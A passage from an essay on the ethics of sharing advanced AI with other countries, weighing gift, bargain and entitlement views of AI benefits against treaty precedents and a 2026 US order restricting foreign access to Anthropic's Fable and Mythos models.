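In every row, Bangladesh does better by joining, so its signature wouldn't show that the terms were fair. The first deal leaves it better off than before and takes nothing away if it refuses. The second makes it accept conditions to keep what it already had. The third looks exactly like the first, but the coalition is attaching conditions to something Bangladesh should have received anyway.

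How to count the $100 million cost depends on what the rules require. Some safety measures, such as stopping a laboratory from releasing a dangerous virus, are duties that every state has towards its neighbours, so a coalition that pays Bangladesh to carry them out is being generous. But if the rules mainly protect American companies from competition, Bangladesh has no duty to adopt them, and the coalition is paying it to comply.

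The three deals correspond to different views of what the benefits are:

- If they are a *gift*, the giver may choose the recipients and attach almost any decent condition.
- If they are part of a *bargain*, both sides must keep to the terms, and neither may exploit the other's desperation or mislead it. A state that turns down a fair bargain has no claim to the reward.
- If they are an *entitlement*, the giver can't demand anything in return. It may still set conditions that protect other people, just as a government may require a driving test before it lets someone use a public road.

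A country entitled to a powerful model can still have a duty to keep it away from criminals. Requiring Bangladesh, for example, to vote with the United States at the UN would be different, because that has nothing to do with using the model safely.

An entitlement that belongs to people also can't depend entirely on their government's choices. If Congo refuses to join a coalition, the farmer herself hasn't refused anything. Withholding a dangerous model from an untrustworthy government may be justified, but that doesn't justify withholding vaccines or cash that a charity could give her directly. In a bargain between states, by contrast, her government's refusal ordinarily excludes her too, however badly it represents her.

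### Three earlier agreements

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest precedent for trading restraint for benefits. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, other parties promised to help them with it, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The states without weapons have received help, including training and technical projects through the International Atomic Energy Agency. But more than half a century later the five still have their weapons, and Dennis and colleagues note that this inequality has become increasingly contentious. India never signed the treaty and has tested nuclear weapons, yet in 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology. A large country that others want as a partner can sometimes get the benefits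 without accepting the condition, but a country with less influence, such as Bangladesh, probably couldn't.

The deep seabed regime gives outsiders a legal claim to a share of the benefits. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares minerals beneath the high seas the "common heritage of mankind" and requires an international authority to share the financial benefits fairly. The original text also obliged mining companies to make their technology available on fair terms, but rich countries objected, and a 1994 agreement removed that obligation. Thirty years later, the authority had issued contracts only for exploration, so it had no mining royalties to share. A treaty that declared AI a common heritage could also leave outsiders with a claim but no income if host states agreed to it only after removing whatever would cost them money.

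Outsiders can gain a share of benefits when they have something to withhold, as countries have done with pathogen samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later governments agreed on a framework under which manufacturers that receive pandemic flu samples commit to benefits such as reserving vaccines for the WHO. The framework did not cover Covid-19, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. Under the pandemic agreement of May 2025, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their pandemic products available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation, but governments left the detailed terms to a later annex. Wiaterek and Snoeij conclude that countries supplying genetic resources have usually failed to get the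 resulting products in return.

Indonesia could stop supplying samples that researchers needed, but outsiders can no longer withhold most of the text AI developers want from them, because developers have already copied it. Countries with minerals, large markets or many data labellers can still bargain, though if labellers in only one country refuse to work without better terms, they may lose the work to another country.

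### When safety justifies refusing access

A claim to AI's benefits doesn't entitle anyone to endanger other people. If a model would help anyone design a deadly virus, its developer may refuse it to the clerk, even if she has such a claim and would use the model only for invoices. But for the refusal to be justified, the model must add a serious danger beyond what people can already do with other tools, refusing access must reduce that danger, and no narrower measure should work nearly as well. Whoever decides should also apply the same test to their own citizens or explain why nationality matters, and review the restriction as the facts change.

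The order of June 12 (Decision B) met these conditions poorly, as far as outsiders could tell. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and found a few minor software flaws. It said those flaws were already known and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and officials may have had evidence they could not publish. But if the company was right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 prevented very little.

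The way the order ended also suggests that a narrower measure was available. The government lifted most of the restrictions after about three weeks. By then, Anthropic had added safeguards that block the technique in most cases, promised to look for further risks, and offered officials earlier access to some future models, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The new safeguards respond to what a user asks the model to do, and work the same way in Ohio and Dhaka. Officials could reply that the safeguards took time to build and that a short suspension was sensible in the meantime, but that argument better supports suspending the models for everybody than barring only foreigners.

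Refusing access can also leave people less safe. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to an early version of Mythos, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost it. ENISA should be among the last users to lose access because it helps protect hundreds of millions of people.

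Anthropic's own restrictions on Mythos 5 are easier to defend. Mythos and Fable share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to selected partners for defensive work and sold Fable to the public. Fable does nearly everything the clerk needs, and the restrictions mainly withhold dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can still ask how the company chooses its partners.

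A host state may owe outsiders something even when it is right to refuse them a model. A city may be right to quarantine a healthy traveller to protect everyone else, but it should feed her and perhaps make up her lost wages. Similarly, outsiders who are refused a model for the world's safety bear a loss for everyone's benefit. Suppose a future order removes a model that has saved the clerk an hour a day for years. Over three weeks she loses 15 hours, worth $30 if she earns $2 an hour. That is as much as five years of the $6 payout.

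Instead of paying cash, the host state could meet this debt by offering a safer or older model, scanning Bangladeshi hospitals' software for flaws, or sharing the medicines that the restricted model helps to discover. How much it must do depends on the kind of claim. If the clerk was entitled to the benefit, the state should provide the nearest safe substitute. If her employer only bought a service, the employer can demand a refund and any notice the contract promised. If access was a gift, she can ask only for enough warning to make other plans.

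### Pacing and gatekeeping

Pakistan warned at the UN that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pacing and gatekeeping can look alike to Pakistan, since it doesn't get a more capable model in either case. If the United States and China stop training more capable models (Decision A), Americans wait along with Pakistanis. If they keep building such models for their own companies and armies but stop selling them abroad, only outsiders wait.

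A pause that binds everyone can still later leave a few governments deciding who may develop advanced AI. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers would need approval to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power. An international network of government AI safety institutes would examine the models and could have development paused if the risk was unacceptable. But the institutes they list are in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A Pakistani developer would need approval from examiners who work for other governments, and those governments might want to protect their own companies. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional institutes to support states that have none, which would help if experts from those states had real authority in them.

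Some proposals go further and let only one joint international laboratory train the most powerful models. This would prevent a race, but it would also give one institution control over access to those models. Outsiders could reasonably accept it only if the laboratory shared what it made on terms that its strongest members couldn't change by themselves.

Slowing development would hurt outsiders, who may be waiting for a treatment or a better-paid job. But a pause in training new models wouldn't prevent anyone from sharing existing ones. The farmer's clinic could benefit from those for years if it had electricity, an internet connection and someone to maintain the equipment. A host state that asks her to wait for the next model for safety reasons could help provide these during the pause, since delaying them would be much harder to justify on safety grounds.
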